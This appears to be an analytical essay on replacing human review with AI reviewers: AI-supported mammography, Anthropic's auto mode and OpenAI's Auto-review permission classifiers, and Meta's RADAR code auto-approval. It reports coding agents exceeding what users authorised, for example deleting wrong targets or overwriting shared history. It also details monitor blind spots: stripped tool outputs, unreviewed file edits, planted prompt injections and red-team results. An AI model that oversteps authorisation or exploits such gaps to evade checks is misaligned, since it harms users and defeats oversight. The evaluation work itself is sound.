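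The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, against 45 in the control group. These are the cancers most likely to be overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for mortality. If so, AI-supported reading is probably not much worse for mortality, since the trial showed only that it was probably not much worse for interval cancers.

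### One centre, one product version and experienced readers

All the reading took place at one centre, on images from one make of machine, during one round of screening. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read images alone. The team collected no data on race or ethnicity. A clinic with junior readers or different equipment can't assume it would get the same result.

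Clinics that adopt AI now may also get a later version of Transpara than the one in the trial. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. These figures make a serious decline unlikely on similar images, but they don't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. They also leave open whether such evidence should be enough to approve an update.

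Many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Lång describes introducing it as "a rather low bar", since in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems. But the 2023 safety analysis, of which Lång was the lead author, stated that clinics would also need a system for monitoring the AI's performance.

### Readers who rely on the AI

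A radiologist who reads alone with an AI's advice may read less carefully because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestions, including by relaxing when it flags nothing.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. Their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second when they used AI.

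Suppose an AI misses ten of 100 cancers. At those rates, readers would find about seven of the ten on their own but only four when using the AI. The AI would then have to help them find at least three more of the other 90 to make up the difference.

The experiment probably overstates the problem. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, and the readers had little experience of working with it. False alarms did not mislead them in the same way, and on harmless cases it had flagged, they were more often right with the AI than without it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study led by Gommers, in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. The two results are compatible if AI helps readers when it is right and misleads them when it misses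 something.

MASAI's radiologists may have been less vigilant when they saw a low score. If so, the AI group's 82 interval cancers already include any that they missed as a result and that surfaced during follow-up. The results of a trial that randomises the whole workflow include the effects of automation bias, even if the trial doesn't measure it separately. But MASAI's results reflect only the bias that developed during 20 months of screening, among radiologists who also regularly read images without AI. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage over-reliance later.

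An update could then do harm unnoticed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, who expects that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from its own population.

### Readers who lose practice

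The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the drop. Sánchez found no other direct evidence.

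MASAI could not have detected such a loss, because the same radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, which kept the better readers from being concentrated in one group. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, the control group's results would have worsened, and the AI would have looked better by comparison. The control group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the programme's usual rate, so a large decline during the trial is unlikely, but a smaller or slower one remains possible.

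Training new readers could be a bigger problem. Under the trial's rules, newcomers could not read alone for two years, and only about 7% of examinations went to two readers. One in 14 of those contained a cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. Newcomers who trained mainly on those examinations would see many cancers but few of the ordinary images they would later have to clear alone. Clinics could set aside other images for training, but this would reduce the saving.

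### Trials that remove more human reading

MASAI provides no direct evidence on letting AI clear women without a human reader, but its early figures suggest how many cancers this might miss. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. An AI that cleared all those women by itself would have missed all six and saved more than 30,000 readings. Some health services might accept that trade-off, particularly if radiologists could use the time to find more cancers elsewhere.

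AITIC, a Spanish trial in Córdoba, tested this kind of workflow. Under the AI strategy, no human read the low-risk examinations, and two human readers read the rest with AI support. According to Cancer.fr, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard double reading, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate was 14.8% higher and did not meet the criterion for non-inferiority.

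But no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, each of the 31,301 women's examinations went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the program that AITIC used. The paired design needs fewer women than a randomised trial, but any interval cancer must have got past both strategies, so interval cancers can't show which is safer.

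The Stockholm study ScreenTrustCAD, which AuntMinnie describes, had the same limitation. It compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists in 55,581 women in 2021 and 2022. It replaced the second reader more directly than MASAI did, but it did not randomise the women.

Britain's EDITH trial will be a randomised comparison of AI with a second human reader. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. On some clinic days two people will read the images, on others one person and then an AI will read them, and on the rest an AI will sort them much as in MASAI. At least one person will read every image, and people will settle any disagreement about whether to recall a woman. The registry lists the trial as recruiting, with enrolment planned from May 2026 to November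 2028, so late 2026 is too early for results.

EDITH's first analysis will compare cancers found and women recalled. A later analysis will compare interval cancers, after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening. If the early results are good, the health service will have to decide whether to introduce the AI then or wait to find out whether fewer women were wrongly cleared.

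### Why this trial was possible

The MASAI trial needed enough cancers to compare its two groups. Doctors found 775 among the 105,915 women, at screening or afterwards, and the 175 interval cancers were barely enough to meet a 20% margin. The hypothetical nuclear plant has only 20 dangerous procedures a year, which is too few for such a trial.

The trial also needed a later check that did not depend on the readers or the AI. Interval cancers provided one because they were eventually diagnosed, whichever reader had missed them. Each woman needed two years of follow-up, and the final results appeared in January 2026, about three years after the last woman joined. By then there was a newer version of the software. The cancers had not changed in response to the software, but people who submit code for review might learn which changes an AI approves, and a three-year-old result would then be much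 less useful.

Finally, the team needed permission to randomise, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the trial and waived written consent. Women could opt out when they came for screening, but only 127 did in the first 80,160 visits. The protocol also allowed the team to stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. A stopping rule can limit the harm here because each missed cancer affects one woman, and the team can see a bad trend before most of the women have enrolled. It would offer little protection in a trial where the reviewer's first miss could destroy an aircraft.

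## Coding agents: a classifier in place of the user's approval

Companies that make coding agents can test a reviewer much faster than the breast-screening team could, because they can show a person a command they already know is dangerous, without running it. The breast-screening team had to wait years to learn which cancers its readers had missed.

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and acts on the user's computer by editing files, running commands and fetching material from the internet. Some of these actions can delete a database or publish a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so the makers of these agents had them ask the user for permission first. The safety function of the permission prompt is to stop the agent from running any command that destroys data, exposes secrets or goes beyond what the user authorised.

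In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving these decisions to a second AI model. Anthropic's system, auto mode, became the default for new sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By late November it was the default on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

The current documentation from Anthropic sets out a fixed order of decisions, with a few exceptions at each step:

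1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run anything, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. It approves actions that only read files, and edits to files in the project folder, without consulting the classifier. Edits to certain protected files don't get this treatment.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network.
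4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original two-stage classifier. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and was told to err towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage considered the same material again and reasoned through it before deciding. The second stage could only overturn blocks, so it could remove false alarms but not catch dangers that the first stage had missed. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a small set of real dangerous actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to avoid blocking so many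 harmless actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, and now also the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions, and a separate program scans that output for them. As a result, the classifier often can't check facts. If the agent cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

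The classifier in auto mode also reviews fewer actions than the user did. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, but in auto mode it makes ordinary edits to the project without prior review. Anthropic's reason is that users can inspect and reverse these edits later through version control. That is reasonable for source code, but much less so for a file whose contents take effect immediately.

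Returning to manual approval works only if someone is there to answer. Unattended runs usually have nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can usually edit project files and run commands but can't reach the internet. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second Codex agent answers these requests, and calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second agent gets requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, so it covers nearly the same actions as the user would. Neither reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

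OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's messages and tool outputs, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. The extra information should help it judge whether an action fits the request, but also exposes it to text that the agent or an attacker wrote. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

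### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the replacement is a study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study and approved or rejected the agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. They gave the same commands to auto mode.

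Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Both blocked 137 commands, auto mode alone blocked 800, testers alone blocked 6, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. Because both reviewers judged the same commands, the difference depends only on the 806 cases in which they disagreed:

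difference = (800 − 6) ÷ 1,053 = 75.4 percentage points

standard error = √(800 + 6 − 794² ÷ 1,053) ÷ 1,053 = 1.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 73 to 78 points in auto mode's favour. Auto mode would pass a non-inferiority test here with any margin.

That interval assumes 1,053 unrelated commands, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different ones it used. If there were only 20, and auto mode reliably blocked 18 of them, its score would be about the same. But with only 20 different commands as evidence, its true miss rate on similar commands could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Auto mode would still be clearly better than these testers, who missed 86%, but the claim that it catches about 89% of dangerous commands would be much less certain.

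The table also shows how much the testers would add as a second check. They caught 14% of commands overall, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that auto mode missed. If the two reviewers' failures were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, cutting the miss rate from 11.0% to 9.5%. With the 6 they did catch, it would have fallen only to 10.4%.

Tester fatigue probably does not explain this overlap, because auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long a session had lasted. It is more likely that some of the dangerous commands looked ordinary to both people and the classifier. This is a mild case of common-cause failure, and it means that a user kept as a backstop may miss some of the same commands the classifier misses.

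### Which human the study measured

A miss rate of 86% is so high that the choice of comparison group needs as much scrutiny as the classifier. The testers were working on somebody else's project and would not have lost any of their own files if they made a mistake, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

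They also lacked knowledge that a project's owner would have. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files the computer can regenerate, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history. Nobody can tell from the text of the command which of these will happen, but a developer who knows the second project might remember what it does there.

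Anthropic argues that ordinary users are no better than its testers, because they approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if danger is rare. Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This shows that they don't approve everything, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design.

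Testers in the study blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment. A habit would probably also affect developers working on a live system, while indifference to a test environment might not.

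Other research suggests the habit is common at work too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents did so more often than those who hadn't. Developers of safety-critical systems also did so more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. An organisation therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also approve actions carefully. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and approving an action without close review doesn't necessarily mean missing a danger.

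Many developers review an agent's requests more carefully in some situations than in others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants examined a request depended on the importance of the task, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time available. The same person might approve a command on a scratch project with little scrutiny but study it on a production server, so a miss rate averaged over both situations would not describe either one accurately.

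*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher human baseline. Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and file deletions. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven, and an automated reviewer in another group blocked about 54%. Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They had just practised on examples and saw only 18 prompts, described in plain language. More than a third of the actions also deserved a refusal, which tends to keep people alert. The automated reviewer wasn't auto mode, and the tasks were different, so the 60% can't replace Anthropic's 14%. But the gap shows that people's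 performance at approving an agent's actions can vary at least fourfold with the setting.

Auto mode could miss more dangerous commands than a careful developer would. If 1,000 dangerous commands reach the prompt, an approver like Anthropic's testers lets through about 864 and auto mode lets through about 110. A developer who catches 95% would let through 50, so replacing that developer with auto mode would more than double the misses. Nobody has published a miss rate for such developers, and few may be able to stay that attentive over hundreds of prompts. In its original account of auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

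At the other extreme, some users have no reviewer at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that allow some commands in advance. Auto mode can improve safety in a session that would otherwise have no checks, even if it doesn't match a human reviewer's judgement.

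### What else a permission prompt does

The study measured only whether reviewers stopped a dangerous command. Approval prompts also give users a chance to notice that the agent has gone wrong in more ordinary ways. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. Users can still watch the agent in auto mode, but prompts no longer make them look at it every few minutes.

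Auto mode may also increase the amount of work that needs checking. Anthropic reports that teams and enterprises that adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. This increase matters little if auto mode replaces an approver who misses 86% of dangerous commands, because the volume would have to grow almost eightfold before auto mode let through more of them than the approver did. It matters more if auto mode replaces a careful developer.

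### Real mistakes by real agents

Before the August study, Anthropic had tested the original classifier on 52 actions that its employees' agents had attempted. In each case the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to estimate how many such actions people miss. Anthropic also compared different versions of the classifier on the same set, so the final figure may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

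In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request can sound like permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

Users have their biggest advantage over a classifier in this kind of case, because they know what they meant. The August study could hardly measure that advantage, since the researchers inserted the dangerous commands themselves and so the commands were unrelated to anything the tester wanted. A better test of the user's contribution would have developers work on their own projects and show them an action that goes slightly beyond what they asked for.

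Anthropic also compared outcomes in ordinary use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

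This test comes closer to measuring harm than any of the others, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful flagged sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, which would reverse the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The model that graded the sessions may have judged harm much as the classifier did, and would then tend to miss the classifier's mistakes.

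### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently in April 2026 and got a much worse result (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling an old computing job or deleting outdated files. The right targets were mixed with similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job" for a particular ticket when colleagues had jobs with nearly identical names. For each request, the team fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised.

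The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target it should have left alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

Part of this was because the classifier never sees edits to files in the project folder. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), and the 51 that were unsafe all went through. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead, without intending to evade the check. Under manual approval, Claude Code would normally have asked the user about these edits.

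The classifier also made many errors on the actions it did evaluate, missing 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). Ji and colleagues suggest that it relied on how sweeping an action looked and did not check whether the user had authorised each target. Often it couldn't have checked, because it couldn't see the lists of jobs and owners that the agent had read.

No people took the same test, so the results don't show that auto mode is worse than a user. Users who click through prompts might have approved all 142 unsafe actions. The test environments were artificial, and an AI model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added many rules, so the percentages may no longer apply. Ordinary edits in the project folder still skip the classifier.

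### How the miss rates fit together

The three miss rates for auto mode come from very different sets of dangerous actions, and only the August study tested people on the same items as auto mode.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed by auto mode | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 86% |
| Anthropic's own incidents | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
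| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions on the wrong targets, after ambiguous requests | 81% | Not measured |

These figures can all be true because some dangers are easier to recognise than others. A command that is dangerous whoever runs it is easy to recognise, but deleting one job is dangerous only if it's the wrong job, and the classifier may not have the information to tell. The miss rate in practice depends on how often each kind of danger comes up. If 90% of dangerous actions were like those in the August study and 10% like those in the stress test, auto mode would miss about 18% of them. With an even split, it would miss about 46%. Nobody has published the real proportions, and they will differ between a student's homework and a company's servers.

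An organisation could estimate the mix from its own incidents, counting the severe ones separately. The stress test is probably the more relevant warning for a team whose agents work mostly on shared systems with similar-looking targets. The August study is the better guide for someone who runs agents on a personal project and approves every prompt by reflex.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's published results for Auto-review can't show whether it catches more than a user does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample from the company's own staff, which they compared with requests that users had approved. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this measure. The figure shows that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, which is what it was meant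 to measure.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The snapshot doesn't include an independent check of the 713 approvals, so it doesn't show whether any of those actions were dangerous.

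OpenAI measured safety by *recall*, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions and 99.3% on three kinds of synthetic attack, though the latter fell to 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of those extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Recall was 96.1% on a harder test, but there the reviewer got credit if it rejected at least one action in a sequence, which is easier than catching every dangerous action.

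OpenAI used synthetic cases because real dangers are rare in its own staff's work, which is a good reason and also why Anthropic inserted its dangerous commands. But OpenAI didn't give the same cases to people. A recall of 90.3% would be much better than that of Anthropic's testers but worse than that of a careful developer who catches 95%. Without a human miss rate on the same items, we can't tell which comparison applies to OpenAI's users. OpenAI could measure that rate by showing its synthetic requests to Codex users who still approve actions manually, as long as none of the requests could take effect.

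### Attackers and averages

The evidence so far mostly concerns agents that make mistakes. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. Testers acting as attackers have found ways to mislead both companies' reviewers.

A reviewer's average miss rate on a test set is a reasonable guide to how often it will miss similar accidents, because an agent's accidental errors don't depend on the reviewer's weaknesses. Attackers, however, look for whatever the reviewer misses. If a reviewer blocks 993 of 1,000 test attacks, its average miss rate is 0.7%. But an attacker who discovers one of the other seven can use it repeatedly, and the miss rate during that campaign may be close to 100%.

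Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Stopping an agent after repeated blocks limits the attempts within one session but not across thousands of users. Those users all have copies of the same reviewer, so an attack that fools one copy will probably fool many. Human approvers are easier to fool on average, judging by the August study, but they don't all have the same weaknesses.

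Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to look for such weaknesses over two weeks. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets together, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that the changes work beyond the examples Apollo shared. However, the 7% is an average over attacks that Apollo designed before it saw the new version, so an attacker who could study that version might do better.

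Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is very little evidence about the classifier, because even without auto mode the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attempts were also repetitions of only 72 scenarios. By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%, but 72 would put it at about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model rather than the system under test.

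In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of this reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and wants more independent confirmation that it can withstand attacks. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewers like Auto-review to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model's requests may look harmless or the model may act entirely inside the sandbox.

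Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This resembles the simple program in the nuclear example that refuses to put both pumps out of service. If an agent has no password for the production database, it can't use that password to delete anything, even if an attacker has fooled both the agent and its reviewer. Such limits also rule out some useful work, for which the user still has to rely on a reviewer that can be fooled.

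## Code review at Meta: automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta tries to limit the damage from an AI reviewer's mistakes by letting it approve only the changes to the company's own software that seem least likely to cause harm. People review the rest. The system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (a "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change). In a May 2026 paper, Meta reported that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the shared code.

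Meta built RADAR because reviewers were falling behind. In a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI coding agents, and the changes that people landed roughly doubled in length. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. The reviewer's safety function here is to stop any change that would break a running service or expose data. The comparison is with a human reviewer whose queue is growing.

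### How RADAR approves a change

A change written by an AI agent has to pass through these steps, and it goes to a human reviewer if it fails any of the checks:

1. Fixed rules decide whether it is eligible. It must come from an automated source that Meta has vetted, and it can't touch open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, or anything that needs an extra review.
2. A machine-learning model gives it a Diff Risk Score, which must fall below a set percentile. A threshold at the 50th percentile admits the safest half of changes. Some established sources get that threshold, while others get the 20th percentile.
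3. A language model reads the code. It looks for harmless patterns, such as the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as altered business logic. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
4. After conventional automated checks, the change lands by itself. Meta builds in a delay, during which a person can still reject it, and caps how many changes some sources can submit in a day.

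The rules are stricter for changes that people write. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and the author must belong to a team that responds to breakdowns. A change that passes can go live immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets a tighter set of criteria, nobody has to review it.

Some changes skip parts of this process. Simple rule-based edits get no individual AI review once someone has approved the program that makes them. One part of Meta has relaxed the risk-score threshold for bots so far that approval depends mostly on the language model.

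### The headline ratios and their denominators

According to Meta, RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. A revert is a landed change that someone later undoes. A production incident is a safety incident that Meta attributes to a landed change. Meta does not publish the underlying rates or exact dates, and its definitions set no time limit for counting reverts or incidents after a change lands.

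Meta also calculates both rates out of all the changes that RADAR *reviewed*, although RADAR landed only 62% of them. If the other 203,570 never went live, nobody could have reverted them, and including them lowers both rates. Counting only landed changes would then raise the revert ratio from 33% to about 54%, and the incident ratio from one in 50 to about one in 31. If people instead landed many of the 203,570 after reviewing them, the rates partly reflect human decisions.

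A bigger problem is that RADAR selects low-risk changes. Suppose engineers revert 1% of low-risk changes and 3% of all others, whoever reviews them. If RADAR reviews the low-risk changes and humans review the rest, RADAR's revert rate will be one third of the human reviewers' rate, even if its language model approves every change. Meta reports that chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps, but a significance test can't separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the selection.

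Selection could also produce the more impressive incident ratio. Suppose Meta sorts 200,000 changes into a safer and a riskier half, and 100 of them cause incidents. If 98 of those are in the riskier half, the safer half will have about one fiftieth of the riskier half's incident rate, whoever reviews the changes. A risk score that sorted changes this well would be very useful, but the ratio would not be evidence that the reviewing was good.

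The incident ratio does help set an upper limit on the number of incidents caused by removing human review, which can't exceed the number that happened. If other changes cause one incident per 1,000, for example, RADAR's cause one per 50,000, or about seven among the 331,720 it landed. Even a perfect human reviewer could have prevented only those seven. Experts at Meta examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though they were judging in hindsight and Meta doesn't say how many incidents there were. For an organisation that wants to know how much harm it is risking, this upper limit is better evidence than the comparison with other changes, but it covers only harms that Meta recorded as incidents.

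### Relaxing the threshold

Meta raised a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Meta doesn't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Meta concludes that safety held steady, citing the same figures of one third and one fiftieth. Those figures are calculated over all 535,000 changes, including those from before the threshold moved, so they could hide a later deterioration. For example, if engineers reverted 1% of the first 500,000 changes and 3% of the next 35,000, the overall rate would be only 1.13%.

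Comparing RADAR with human reviewers before and after the threshold moves wouldn't solve the problem, because the move alters which changes each of them reviews. Suppose Meta divides all changes into four equal groups, from lowest to highest risk, and engineers revert 1%, 2%, 3% and 6% of the changes in these groups, whoever reviews them. The table shows what happens when the second group moves from human reviewers to RADAR.

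| Situation | Reverts, RADAR | Reverts, human reviewers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the 25th percentile | 1.0% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 50th percentile, no loss from dropping human review | 1.5% | 4.5% | 33% |
| 50th percentile, reverts in the second group rise from 2% to 3% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 44% |

In the second row, both revert rates rise although no change has become riskier, and the ratio matches Meta's headline figure. In the third, dropping human review has increased reverts in the second group by half, yet RADAR's rate is still less than half that of the human reviewers. To find out whether an expansion was safe, Meta would have to compare the newly admitted changes, on their own, with similar changes that people reviewed.

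### Tests that could separate selection from effect

The most direct test would be to let RADAR select changes as it does now, then send a random half of them to human reviewers before they land. Both groups would be equally easy, so a difference in reverts would reflect the difference between reviewers. With a revert rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the formula used earlier gives about 30,600 changes per group. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough within a week or so, although it would then have to wait for reverts.

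Incidents are too rare for this test to be practical. If RADAR's changes cause one incident per 50,000 and Meta would accept at most one more per 50,000, the test would need roughly 620,000 changes per group, more than RADAR had handled in total. Even the breast-screening trial, which counted a far more common outcome, needed more than 100,000 women.

Comparing changes just above and below the risk threshold would disturb the work less. A change at the 49th percentile of risk is much like one at the 51st, but only the first can qualify for automatic approval. If reverts or incidents jump at the threshold, the difference in review is the likely cause. The comparison should include every change on each side, even those that RADAR later sent to people, because counting only the ones it approved would reintroduce selection bias. This method would provide evidence only about changes near the threshold,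 and it would work only if authors couldn't nudge their scores across it.

A test with faults planted in changes that look low-risk would measure the miss rates of both RADAR and human reviewers. Its answer key has to include faults that people overlook. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers, which draws its answer key from several sources. If the benchmark used only human reviewers' comments, then when the AI flagged a real fault that those reviewers had missed, it would be counted as a false alarm.

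Meta's paper reports none of these tests. Meta acknowledges that changes were not randomly assigned and that it can't rule out other explanations. It used a more careful statistical comparison for speed, and reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so Meta presumably means that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long.

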